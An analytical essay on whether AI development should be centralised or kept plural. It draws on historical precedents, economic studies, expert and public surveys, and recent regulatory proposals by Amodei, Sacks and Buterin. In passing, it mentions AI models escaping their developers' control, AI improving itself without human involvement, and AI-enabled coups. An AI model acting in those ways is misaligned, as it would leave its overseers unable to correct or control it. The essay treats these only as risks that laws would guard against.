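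A single institution would also be cheaper to take part in. Hundreds of environmental agreements overlap, each with its own meetings and reports. Rich countries can send delegates to every meeting, but poor countries and charities often can't.

The main argument against central control is that it is slow to negotiate. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. Talks of that length ending in December 2026 would have begun in May 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released.

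Central institutions can also be brittle. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its own procedures in the 1990s. A single institution also gives lobbyists only one target to capture, and its public failure could discredit better proposals that come later. Separate institutions fail completely only if all of them fail at once, but the same few powerful governments could block every one of them.

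Weak participation is the other problem, because countries stay out of agreements with strict rules, and rules mild enough for everyone to accept achieve little. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change left out most legal obligations so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the United States later withdrew anyway.

Other effects depend on an institution's design. When there are several institutions, governments can choose the one that suits them. Rich countries used this freedom to move talks on intellectual property into the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners against landmines also used it, leaving a stalled forum to get a ban. Separate institutions may also come to cooperate. Many trade agreements eventually merged into the WTO, though it took decades. Regular renegotiation and expiry dates can make a central institution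 less brittle.

Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed institution could be beneficial, but a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They recommend monitoring whether existing bodies contradict one another, cooperate and fill gaps. In a later journal article, Cihon, Maas and Kemp add evidence from security treaties, apply the same trade-offs to the possible development of high-level machine intelligence, and reach the same conclusions.

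The examples illustrate each consideration but don't show how often it decides the outcome. The 2020 paper acknowledges that the WTO's power may have come more from American support than from centralisation. The paper also gives two reasons to expect slow talks about AI: a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments.

### The plan for a world atomic authority

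The closest precedent for a single international AI project dates from 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, designed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The experts thought inspectors alone could not stop countries from making bombs, so the authority would have owned the world's fissionable material, run the mines and refineries, and had a monopoly on all work with military uses.

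Countries could still have operated civilian power plants under licence, with fuel the authority had treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Such treatment isn't possible, although experts at the time believed it was. The authority would have spread its facilities among several countries, so that no single country would have them all if the arrangement collapsed. Belfield's proposed AI partnership lacks this protection, because its computing clusters would be in the United States.

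Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a revised plan for international control of atomic energy on June 14, 1946. It left mining and refining to private companies. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and permanent members of the Security Council could not veto the punishment. The first step would have been a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have abandoned the process early while losing little.

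The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, the veto would remain, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. The United States would have had to disarm before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building a bomb.

In December 1946 ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in effect killed it. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed for any of several reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of the year both were negotiating mainly for propaganda, and neither paused its bomb programme.

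There was also little time to set up a central authority over nuclear weapons. Two American science officials warned in 1944 that other countries might catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026), an essay that draws lessons for AI, argues that this test effectively ended the chance of a central authority. By comparison, followers in AI are now only months behind the leaders.

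The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is much weaker than the authority proposed in the Baruch Plan. It inspects nuclear facilities but doesn't own the world's supply of nuclear material. The number of bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959. Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and nine countries had them by the 2020s. But most countries never built any, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Los Alamos National Laboratory credits the Baruch Plan with a lasting influence on nuclear safeguards.

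It is hard to judge how well this mixture worked. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for strict controls on AI, argues that several near misses show how much risk the world accepted when it rejected central control. The near misses are a good reason not to call the outcome a success. But central control was probably never available, and an authority that could punish a great power with atomic weapons might have started the war it was meant to prevent.

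Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from atomic energy:

- Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies develop most AI.
- AI is already valuable throughout the economy, so restricting it costs more.
- Other countries can detect a nuclear test, and nuclear supply chains are easier to control without disrupting industry.
- Once a country can retaliate after any attack, more bombs add little. AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful.
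- Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before the negotiations began.

Most of these differences would make an international AI authority harder to establish than the atomic one that failed. The concentrated supply of advanced chips is the best reason to think it might be easier in one respect. The failed atomic authority is a single historical case, as Zaidi and Dafoe emphasise, and a different decision at one point might have changed the result.

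The failure of the Baruch Plan is also weak evidence against a national authority. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian commission ownership of fissionable material in the United States, and the move met much less resistance than Baruch's proposal for international control. The government had paid for the technology, so there were no established private developers to take over.

### The end of press licensing in England

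The English government lost its central press licenser but kept other means of control. The Licensing Act of 1662 required approval before publication, and under its licenser, Roger L'Estrange, the official *London Gazette* became practically the only newspaper, according to WordDisk's *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. The act also protected the monopoly of the Stationers' Company, the printers' and booksellers' guild.

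The philosopher John Locke lobbied against the act. According to Free Speech History's *1695*, he objected that the monopoly made books more expensive and worse, and that officials could search any house they suspected of holding unlicensed books. He thought people should be free to print whatever they could say, and should answer for it afterwards if it broke the law.

The Licensing Act lapsed on May 3, 1695, according to EBSCO. Parliament let it lapse largely because members did not want to renew a monopoly that the Stationers were widely thought to abuse, according to Literary Encyclopedia's *Lapse of the Licensing Act* (2005). Resentment of that monopoly thus did at least as much to end central control of printing as any principle of free speech.

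The government then relied mainly on the law of seditious libel, which it used against Daniel Defoe, among others. According to an essay published by Gale, the law covered almost any written criticism of the government, and penalties could include heavy fines and indefinite imprisonment. Parliament later taxed newspapers, which reduced their size and circulation.

Even so, the number of publications grew. According to UWM Libraries, the number of regular newspapers outside London rose from one in 1702 to at least 40 by 1750. History Today's *Newspapers and Politics in the 18th century* reports that annual newspaper production in England rose from under one million copies in 1690 to fourteen million in 1780, or about 3% a year. Better transport and turbulent politics also contributed, and historians disagree about how sharp a break 1695 was. Licensing had also lapsed from 1679 to 1685, when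 Parliament restored it.

The history of printing supports people who compare AI with the printing press, as LeCun does when he asks for many assistants with different opinions. Abolishing the licensor allowed many independent sources to develop, and the country did not collapse. But this history is not evidence for unrestricted acceleration, because printers still faced severe punishment and were liable even for printing what someone else had written. LeCun opposes a similar liability for open-weight developers.

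The comparison with printing fails in two other ways. First, a provincial printer could afford a press, but training a frontier model costs billions of dollars. Removing a licensor would therefore not produce 40 frontier developers, though it might well produce thousands of businesses that adapt open-weight models. Second, an AI agent can act by itself, whereas a pamphlet does harm only through its readers. Punishment after the fact suits harms that a society can survive and trace to someone, such as fraud or defamation, but it is much less useful against a pandemic, the kind of harm that supporters of central control fear most.

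### Two rules with opposite effects

Nobody in 1695 measured what the change did to competition. Economists have measured the effects of two later rules, and got opposite results.

The European Union began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on May 25, 2018. Websites use outside companies, called vendors, to show advertisements, count visitors and host videos, and many of these vendors handle personal data. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software that visited more than 27,000 popular websites while appearing to be a user in France. It recorded each site's vendors once just before enforcement began and 13 more times by early December.

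Within a week of the deadline, the average number of vendors per site fell by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. In advertising, vendor use fell by 24% and concentration rose by 25%.

An invented example shows how dropping vendors can increase concentration. Suppose one large vendor serves 500 websites and five small ones serve 100 each. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index is

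50² + 5 × 10² = 3,000.

If the large vendor loses 20 sites and each small one loses 26, total use falls by 15%. The large vendor's share rises to 56.5% even though it has lost customers, and each small vendor's share falls to 8.7%. The concentration index therefore rises 19%, to about 3,570. Websites may have favoured large vendors because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer.

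The overall effects had disappeared by the end of 2018, though advertising still had 6% fewer vendors per site and was 6% more concentrated. The later results are hard to interpret because the study has no good control group, since the law also affected how sites outside the EU treated European visitors. Vendor use had grown by 6% in the year before the deadline. At that rate, the average site would have used about 15.0 vendors by December. It actually used 14.9, so the law's overall effect was probably small by then. But regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have learned that they could ignore the law. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they could not tell whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

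The Bell System ran most American telephone services, and its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, made over 90% of the country's telephone equipment. The government sued in 1949 to separate the two. A 1956 settlement left Bell intact but barred it from other industries and required it to license 7,820 existing patents for free.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, measured follow-on invention by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared 4,533 Bell patents with 70,180 others from the same years and technical fields that had been cited equally often before 1949. Citations to the two groups followed the same trend until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected without the order. Citations from young, small companies and individual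 inventors increased by 32%, and those from others by 6%.

Companies that already had agreements to use Bell's patents did not cite them more often after the order, so the order probably caused the increase in citations. The size of the increase is less certain, because *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another paper on the same order, puts it at 7%.

| | Data protection law, 2018 | Bell patent order, 1956 |
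|---|---|---|
| Who had to change | Websites and vendors that handled EU residents' data | One dominant company |
| Comparison | The same websites before and after | Bell's patents and similar ones, before and after |
| Main result | Concentration up 17% after a week | Citations by other companies up 17% over six years |
| Where the effect differed | Lasted through 2018 in advertising | No increase in telecommunications |
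| Main weakness | No good control group, little enforcement | Citations measure invention only indirectly |

The two 17% figures measure different things and match by coincidence, but the studies suggest why regulation can help or hurt independent sources. The data protection law made it riskier for customers to deal with any vendor, and small vendors suffered most. The Bell order placed a duty on the dominant company that benefited everyone else. Similarly, a hospital that is liable for its AI supplier's mistakes may prefer a famous supplier, while a rule that makes the leading developer share its technology would help its competitors.

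Forethought's proposal that a leading developer sell rivals the weights of some models resembles the Bell order, but an AI company that had to share its models might invest less. Bell had little reason to cut research after losing its patents because it was a regulated monopoly whose permitted profits depended on its costs. Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast also might not welcome a similar increase in invention, and neither study measured safety.

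The order also failed in the industry it was meant to open. Competitors could use Bell's telephone patents, but Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by others. The same could happen in AI if a company had to share its model but still controlled the cloud service or office software that customers used to access it.

Bell stayed intact partly because the Defense Department depended on its laboratories and lobbied against a breakup. This supports Forethought's worry that a single project and its government would become too entangled for either to check the other. The department intervened again after the government filed a new lawsuit in 1974 but failed this time, and Bell had to give up its local telephone companies in 1984.

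Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that the breakup raised telecommunications patenting by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 31%. They compared technologies in which Bell had been active with similar ones in which it had not. Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but its number of top inventions did not fall. After the breakup, the local telephone companies could buy equipment from any supplier, and the share they bought from Western Electric, Bell's manufacturer, fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986.

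## What experts and the public say about concentration and regulation

AI specialists rank the centralisation of power among the most serious dangers of AI, and large majorities of the public in several countries want AI regulated. The available evidence suggests that those who fear concentrated control and those who oppose regulation are mostly different people, but pollsters rarely ask about both and compare the answers.

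### How 272 specialists rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, they see how the others answered and why, but not who gave which answer, and can revise their own answers. This helps clear up disagreements that come from misunderstandings, and anonymity makes people less likely to defer to the most eminent member. This study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

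Panellists needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other panellists, of whom 163 took part. The other panellists volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Each person rated only the risks they knew well, and 80 claimed expertise in the centralisation of power.

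For each of 24 risks, the panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or the collapse of democracy worldwide. They did this once assuming that nobody took new precautions, and again assuming that governments and companies took "pragmatic" ones.

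| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Racing between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

Centralisation of power came fourth in severity, but the top four scores are so close that their order means little. Its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe was the third highest of these five, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Panellists could also choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Centralisation of power came second, chosen by 23.5% of panellists, behind weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received at most 3/24,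 or 12.5%, on average.

The panel considered the dangers of too few controllers and too many racing developers about equally severe. But it expected "pragmatic" precautions to reduce the chance of catastrophe by more than half for racing and by only about two fifths for centralisation. This supports the view that rules can slow a race without merging the developers, but only weakly, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately left "pragmatic" vague and some panellists may have imagined much stronger policies than others did.

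The 18% is also not an estimate of the chance of a coup, so it can't be compared with Davidson's rough 10% for an AI-enabled coup in the United States. The study's definition of centralisation included an unfair distribution of benefits and growing inequality. One panellist justified a rating by saying that large AI companies might drive start-ups out of business, while another feared that companies would sell data to a government that used it for surveillance. On the study's scale, an authoritarian takeover counted as "severe", and only permanent authoritarian rule or a worldwide collapse of democracy counted as catastrophic.

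The panel's estimate may well be too high. Specialists who volunteer for a study of AI risk are probably more worried than those who don't, and people who study a particular risk may be more worried about it than anyone else. In earlier forecasting research, subject experts often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The panel was also 79% European or North American.

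For most of the 24 risks, the panel rated the responsibility of governments, regulators and standards bodies at 4 or 5 out of 5, and rated that of general-purpose AI developers about the same. One panellist thought undoing the existing concentration of wealth in AI companies would take "a regulatory intervention of unprecedented scale". Many specialists apparently fear concentrated power and still want governments to act. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask whether the world should have one frontier developer or several, or which precautions would work.

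### Trust and regulation in seven countries

The public worries about some forms of concentrated power more than others. When Clearer Thinking, an organisation that runs online psychology studies, asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI, authoritarian control was in the top three, along with misinformation and scams. "Concentration of power" was a separate item and ranked lower.

None of the polls described here compares people's fears of concentrated control of AI with their views on regulation. The closest is a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation", and asked separately how much confidence they had in their government and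 in technology companies.

Average support for regulation was 5.28, between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and ranged from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China. Support was almost unrelated to confidence in government (a correlation of 0.06, which explains about 0.4% of the variation in support) or confidence in technology companies (0.04). Confidence in government still made no clear difference after the researchers controlled for country, age, education and several other factors. Support was about 0.6 points higher among people who saw AI as a risk than among those who saw it as an opportunity.

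Confidence in government and confidence in companies were much more strongly correlated with each other, at 0.44. Someone who distrusts the government is therefore more likely than average to also distrust technology companies, and has no obvious reason to prefer that companies regulate themselves.

Trust mattered more when people chose who should regulate. Each respondent compared nine pairs of hypothetical proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. People were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first, but only 2.9 points more likely if it came from governments. People with more confidence in their government more strongly preferred government rules. Even people with high confidence in technology companies slightly preferred government rules to the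 companies' own.

This is fairly good but limited evidence that distrust of institutions does not turn people against regulation. People can have low confidence in a government without fearing that it will control AI. Even the proposals from technology firms were forms of regulation, so respondents could not choose to leave AI unregulated. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check. Careless answers tend to push correlations towards zero, so the true link between trust and support may be somewhat stronger than 0.06.

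*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports that people who trusted the government were more likely to support both mild and strict regulation of AI. So some people who fear the state probably oppose regulation, as an accelerationist would expect.

The seven-country survey also has discouraging results for supporters of an international authority, which would need the agreement of China and the United States more than anyone else's. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom preferred international rules, but the Chinese preferred national ones and Americans had no clear preference. The American result may reflect a disagreement between the parties. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026), six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with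 other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

A project under American leadership would have a similar problem abroad. In 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government and 32% did not, with trust ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India (*Trust in own country to regulate use of AI*). The median for the United States was 37% trust and 48% distrust, compared with 27% and 60% for China and 53% trust for the European Union (*Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*).

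### Separate answers from American and British polls

In a rough comparison of two surveys, Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust the US government to regulate AI effectively, but more likely to say it had done too little. In the 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the government to regulate AI effectively, IT-Online reported. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 American adults whether the government had done "too little", "too much" or "about the right amount" to regulate AI. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said too little, 22% about right and 8% too much. Among Democrats, 80% said too little, compared with 58% of Republicans.

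The Democrats who distrust the government may not be the same ones who want more regulation, so this comparison cannot show what any individual thinks. Some Democrats may also say "too little" to criticize a Republican president. Trust seems to depend partly on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI.

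In June 2026, 52% of 1,002 registered voters said Big Tech was a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% said the reverse, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. The five-point lead could be due to chance, but the change since 2019, when 58% named big government and 35% named Big Tech, is much too large to be explained that way.

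If the two polls describe the same public, outright opposition to AI regulation is a minority view even among the 47% of Americans who feared big government more. Even if everyone who thought the government had regulated AI too much belonged to that group, they would make up only 8/47, or 17%, of it. At least 15/47, or 32%, of the group would want the government to do more about AI, because the group must overlap with the 68% who wanted more regulation by at least 47 + 68 − 100 = 15% of the public. The true share could be far higher.

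In a British survey in late 2025, 51% of respondents said they did not trust large technology companies to act in the public interest, and 89% said it was important that AI was regulated independently, according to Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*. Because both figures come from the same poll, at least 40% of respondents must hold both views, which is at least 78% of those who distrust the companies. Respondents also worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when it regulated AI. A regulator independent of both the companies and the government would address both concerns. The 89% figure may overstate support for one, though, because few people are likely to tell a pollster that independence is unimportant.

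Many Americans seem to distrust both the government and AI companies. Two-thirds told CBS News in 2026 that government policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure appropriate use of AI, and large majorities thought AI companies were promoting it partly to gain more power. But people who expect policy to fail may still want better policy.

Other survey questions come closer to asking about central authority. In Annenberg's February and March survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours AI regulation. Only 16% would bar states from regulating AI, while half would let states regulate until Congress acts and another 20% would let them do so indefinitely. Many people apparently want the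 federal government to lead on AI regulation without being the only regulator.

### How much the wording matters

Answers in the AI Policy Institute survey also depended on the alternatives offered. When the alternative was a local data centre with no rules aimed at AI, 57% preferred to ban the data centre. Support for the ban fell to 38% when the alternative was a data centre with mandatory safeguards. A majority favoured federal oversight of advanced AI in all eight versions of that question, but support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

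In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults whom they trusted more to decide whether an AI model was safe. They chose the government twice as often as Anthropic, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on*. In another Verasight survey, which asked who should be primarily responsible for the safety of AI, 43% said the companies, 28% the government and 26% an independent body. The two results may be consistent, since people can hold a manufacturer responsible for its product without letting it judge its own safety test.

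Survey panels add other errors. Lundgren and Tallberg used online volunteers, who included too few people with little education. They corrected for this by giving some respondents more weight, so one person's answers in India could count 17 times as much as the average respondent's. The Annenberg Public Policy Center used a better sample, based on random selection, but its figures can still go out of date quickly. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between its two 2026 surveys, even though most respondents took both.

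Polls that find support for "regulation" also don't show which rules people have in mind, such as an expensive licence or a duty to let customers move their data. Most respondents have probably never had to choose between them. A poll could measure which rule people prefer, but not which one would keep AI sources independent.

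## Whether opposing regulation preserves independence

Many people who distrust governments and technology companies still want rules for AI, but polls cannot show which rules would keep AI sources independent. Some prominent opponents of regulation think almost any serious AI rule leads towards central control. If they are right, protecting independent sources means opposing almost all serious regulation.

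### Thiel's argument about a world state

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, puts the argument in religious terms. In lectures in 2025, he described the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power before the end of the world, as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". According to Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures*, he named Bostrom, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as "legionnaires" who argue for world government. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later essay in which Thiel and Sam Wolfe developed the idea, portraying such people as naive and unaware of whom they are helping.

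Without the theology, the argument is roughly this:

1. People come to fear that a technology will destroy civilisation.
2. The fear seems to justify emergency action by all countries together, so governments agree on treaties, common rules and moratoriums.
3. These agreements need institutions that can watch and punish everyone.
4. A ruler who promises "peace and safety" can later take over the institutions and govern the world through them.

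Caplan gave a similar warning about movements that demand great sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe. Thiel's best evidence is that governments have already built something like this for money. Tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of international payments had separate purposes, but he says that together they prevent Americans from escaping taxation anywhere in the world.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from treaties to institutions strong enough to rule. The plan for a world atomic authority failed, and the Paris Agreement imposes few legal obligations. International bodies have more often been too weak to do their jobs than strong enough to take over. Thiel could reply that AI will make enforcement much easier, so the weakness of past treaties is a poor guide to future ones. That possibility is a good reason to care about who would run an AI treaty, but not to reject every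 domestic safety law.

The argument also doesn't show that a world without AI rules would be safer from central control. Thiel calls the United States "ground zero of the one-world state" and of the resistance to it. A government can buy surveillance technology without any law on AI, and the columnist Ross Douthat has suggested to Thiel that Palantir's products could serve the Antichrist. A law limiting such purchases would regulate AI and make central control harder.

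Lichtenberg points out that Thiel's description of the Antichrist exactly fits the people who want to regulate Thiel. Palantir depends on government contracts, and Thiel was an early investor in dozens of AI companies. This financial interest doesn't refute his argument. Lichtenberg also makes a better objection, that nobody can discuss whether a rule is well designed if everyone who proposes rules is treated as helping the Antichrist.

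### How rules can favour the largest companies

The other argument against regulation, that it favors large labs, is less dramatic and has more evidence. On November 30, 2026, Amodei published an outline of a law for frontier AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called it "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks argued that the plan would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

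A fixed cost, one that does not depend on a company's size, takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If complying with a law costs every developer $5 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it on compliance, and a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. If developers would otherwise keep 20% of their revenue as profit, those with revenue below $25 million cannot afford to comply.

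Large companies may even gain from such a law. Suppose the developers that shut down had combined revenue of $500 million, and one large company takes over a tenth of it. At a 20% profit margin, that company earns an extra $10 million, twice what it spends on compliance. It would then have a financial reason to support the law even if it made nobody safer.

Costs can also rise with the number of models, which is the strongest part of Sacks's objection. If testing a model for safety costs $100,000, a laboratory with one model pays that once, but a company that adapts a model for each of 200 customers pays $20 million. However, Amodei's proposals are about frontier models, so most custom models would be exempt unless the law treated every adaptation of a frontier model as a new one.

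Lawmakers can limit the burden by exempting small developers. If a law applies only above a revenue threshold T, no developer spends more than F/T of its revenue on compliance. With F at $5 million and T at $500 million, the limit is 1%. But the exemption also covers dangerous small developers. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that people can download and customise.

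Companies can also capture a regulator by helping to write its rules. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.
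- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.
- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment.
- Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.
- The law would override some state AI laws.

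This can happen without bribery. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published ideas would look like as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this explanation in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and rejects it, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to a wise but very slow tree. If legislators are that slow, a company with a finished draft has an advantage.

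Critics of the draft complained that it was too weak, the opposite of Sacks's complaint about the later plan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the backlash put Anthropic on the defensive. An incumbent can gain from strict rules that only it can afford, or from weak rules that block stricter ones. The possibility of capture is therefore a reason to look closely at who wrote a rule, but not a reason to have no rules. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

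### What Amodei proposes

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposes five elements for a law instead, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
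2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with roughly the access an employee has.
4. A speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, developers might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
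5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The suggested wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it delayed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. In September, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Amodei responds to such suggestions by saying that a single company that refuses to cooperate can still put the public at risk. A company that slows down alone may also lose customers to that rival.

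Parts of the plan would restrict the leaders most, so regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the whole plan. In the toy model of economies of scale (s) and imitation (d), a leader settles at d/(d − s) times its follower's capability, or 3 times when s = 0.20 and d = 0.30. If the waiting period applied mainly to the leader and cut s to 0.15, the ratio would fall to 2.

But Amodei also wants strong chip export controls, limits on China's remote use of data centres, and a crackdown on distillation. These would slow imitation, at least by Chinese companies. If they cut d from 0.30 to 0.225, the leader would settle at 0.225/0.075, or 3 again, and the waiting period would not have narrowed its lead over those followers. Amodei has a serious reason for the restrictions, because without them a slowdown at home would help rivals that had not agreed to it. But the restrictions would still protect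 Anthropic from some of its cheapest competitors.

How a law slows the industry also affects plurality. If every developer may improve its models by at most 50% a year, a leader that is twice as capable as its follower can stay twice as capable, whereas a limit on only the most advanced models lets followers catch up. Amodei's outline leaves this choice open, though it matters more for plurality than most of the testing requirements.

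### Rules that Buterin would accept

Buterin shares much of the fear of central control but supports some rules, so his position is a good test of whether that fear requires opposing all regulation. In his 2025 essay on d/acc, he begins by cautioning that most regulation fits the technology of the moment too closely, and that safety rules usually exempt a government's own military and the companies that work closely with it. He thinks a military is the most likely culprit if AI causes a catastrophe. A law that restrained everyone except the military could therefore concentrate power without addressing the greatest danger.

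Buterin's first choice is liability, which lets people who are harmed sue afterwards. He would place liability on the users of AI where possible, because they decide what it does. Being liable would lead them to prefer AI that stays responsive to them. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, though, so he would also consider liability for developers and for companies that offer models as a service. One unusual proposal would hold the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI uses it to cause a disaster, which would give them a strong reason to secure it.

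Sacks also prefers liability to a system of approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). So although he accused Amodei of regulatory capture, he still wants legal constraints on AI companies. Under the European Union's stricter product liability rules, which take effect on December 9, 2026, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective, but not that its maker was careless.

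Liability doesn't require a licensor, but it can also favour large companies, because they can afford lawyers and insurance. It also deters small companies less than large ones. If a developer has $5 million and causes $1 billion in damage, it can pay at most $5 million, and the victims bear the rest. Requiring insurance would help, but insurers might then decide who could afford to build AI. LeCun's worry that companies will stop publishing weights applies to developer liability too. Buterin partly answers this by linking liability to control, so that a developer owes less for a model it can no longer control.

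He has also considered rules that spread technology. *Balance of power* mentions European standards such as the common USB-C charger, which make it harder for a company to lock in customers, and bans on non-compete agreements, which make it harder for a company to keep knowledge to itself. He also favours interoperability that doesn't require the dominant company's consent, such as other people's apps that work with its service. The equivalent for AI would let customers move their conversation histories, settings and tools to another provider. Such rules restrict companies to keep independent sources in business.

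Buterin's most drastic proposal is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. He would use it only if liability seemed too weak. One version would put a secure component in every industrial AI chip. The chip would keep running only if it received a signature each week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so nobody could exempt their own data centres.

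Because the chips need all three signatures, any one body can stop them by refusing to sign. If each body has an independent 2% chance of wrongly refusing in a given year, the chance of a mistaken pause is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%.

If two signatures were enough, a pause would require two bodies to refuse, and the chance of a mistaken pause would fall to about 0.12%. But a justified pause would also be less likely. If each body has a 70% chance of recognising a real emergency, the chance of a pause in one is 97.3% when a single refusal is enough and 78.4% when two are needed. Buterin's version, which needs only one refusal, makes sense if missing a real emergency is much worse than an unnecessary pause.

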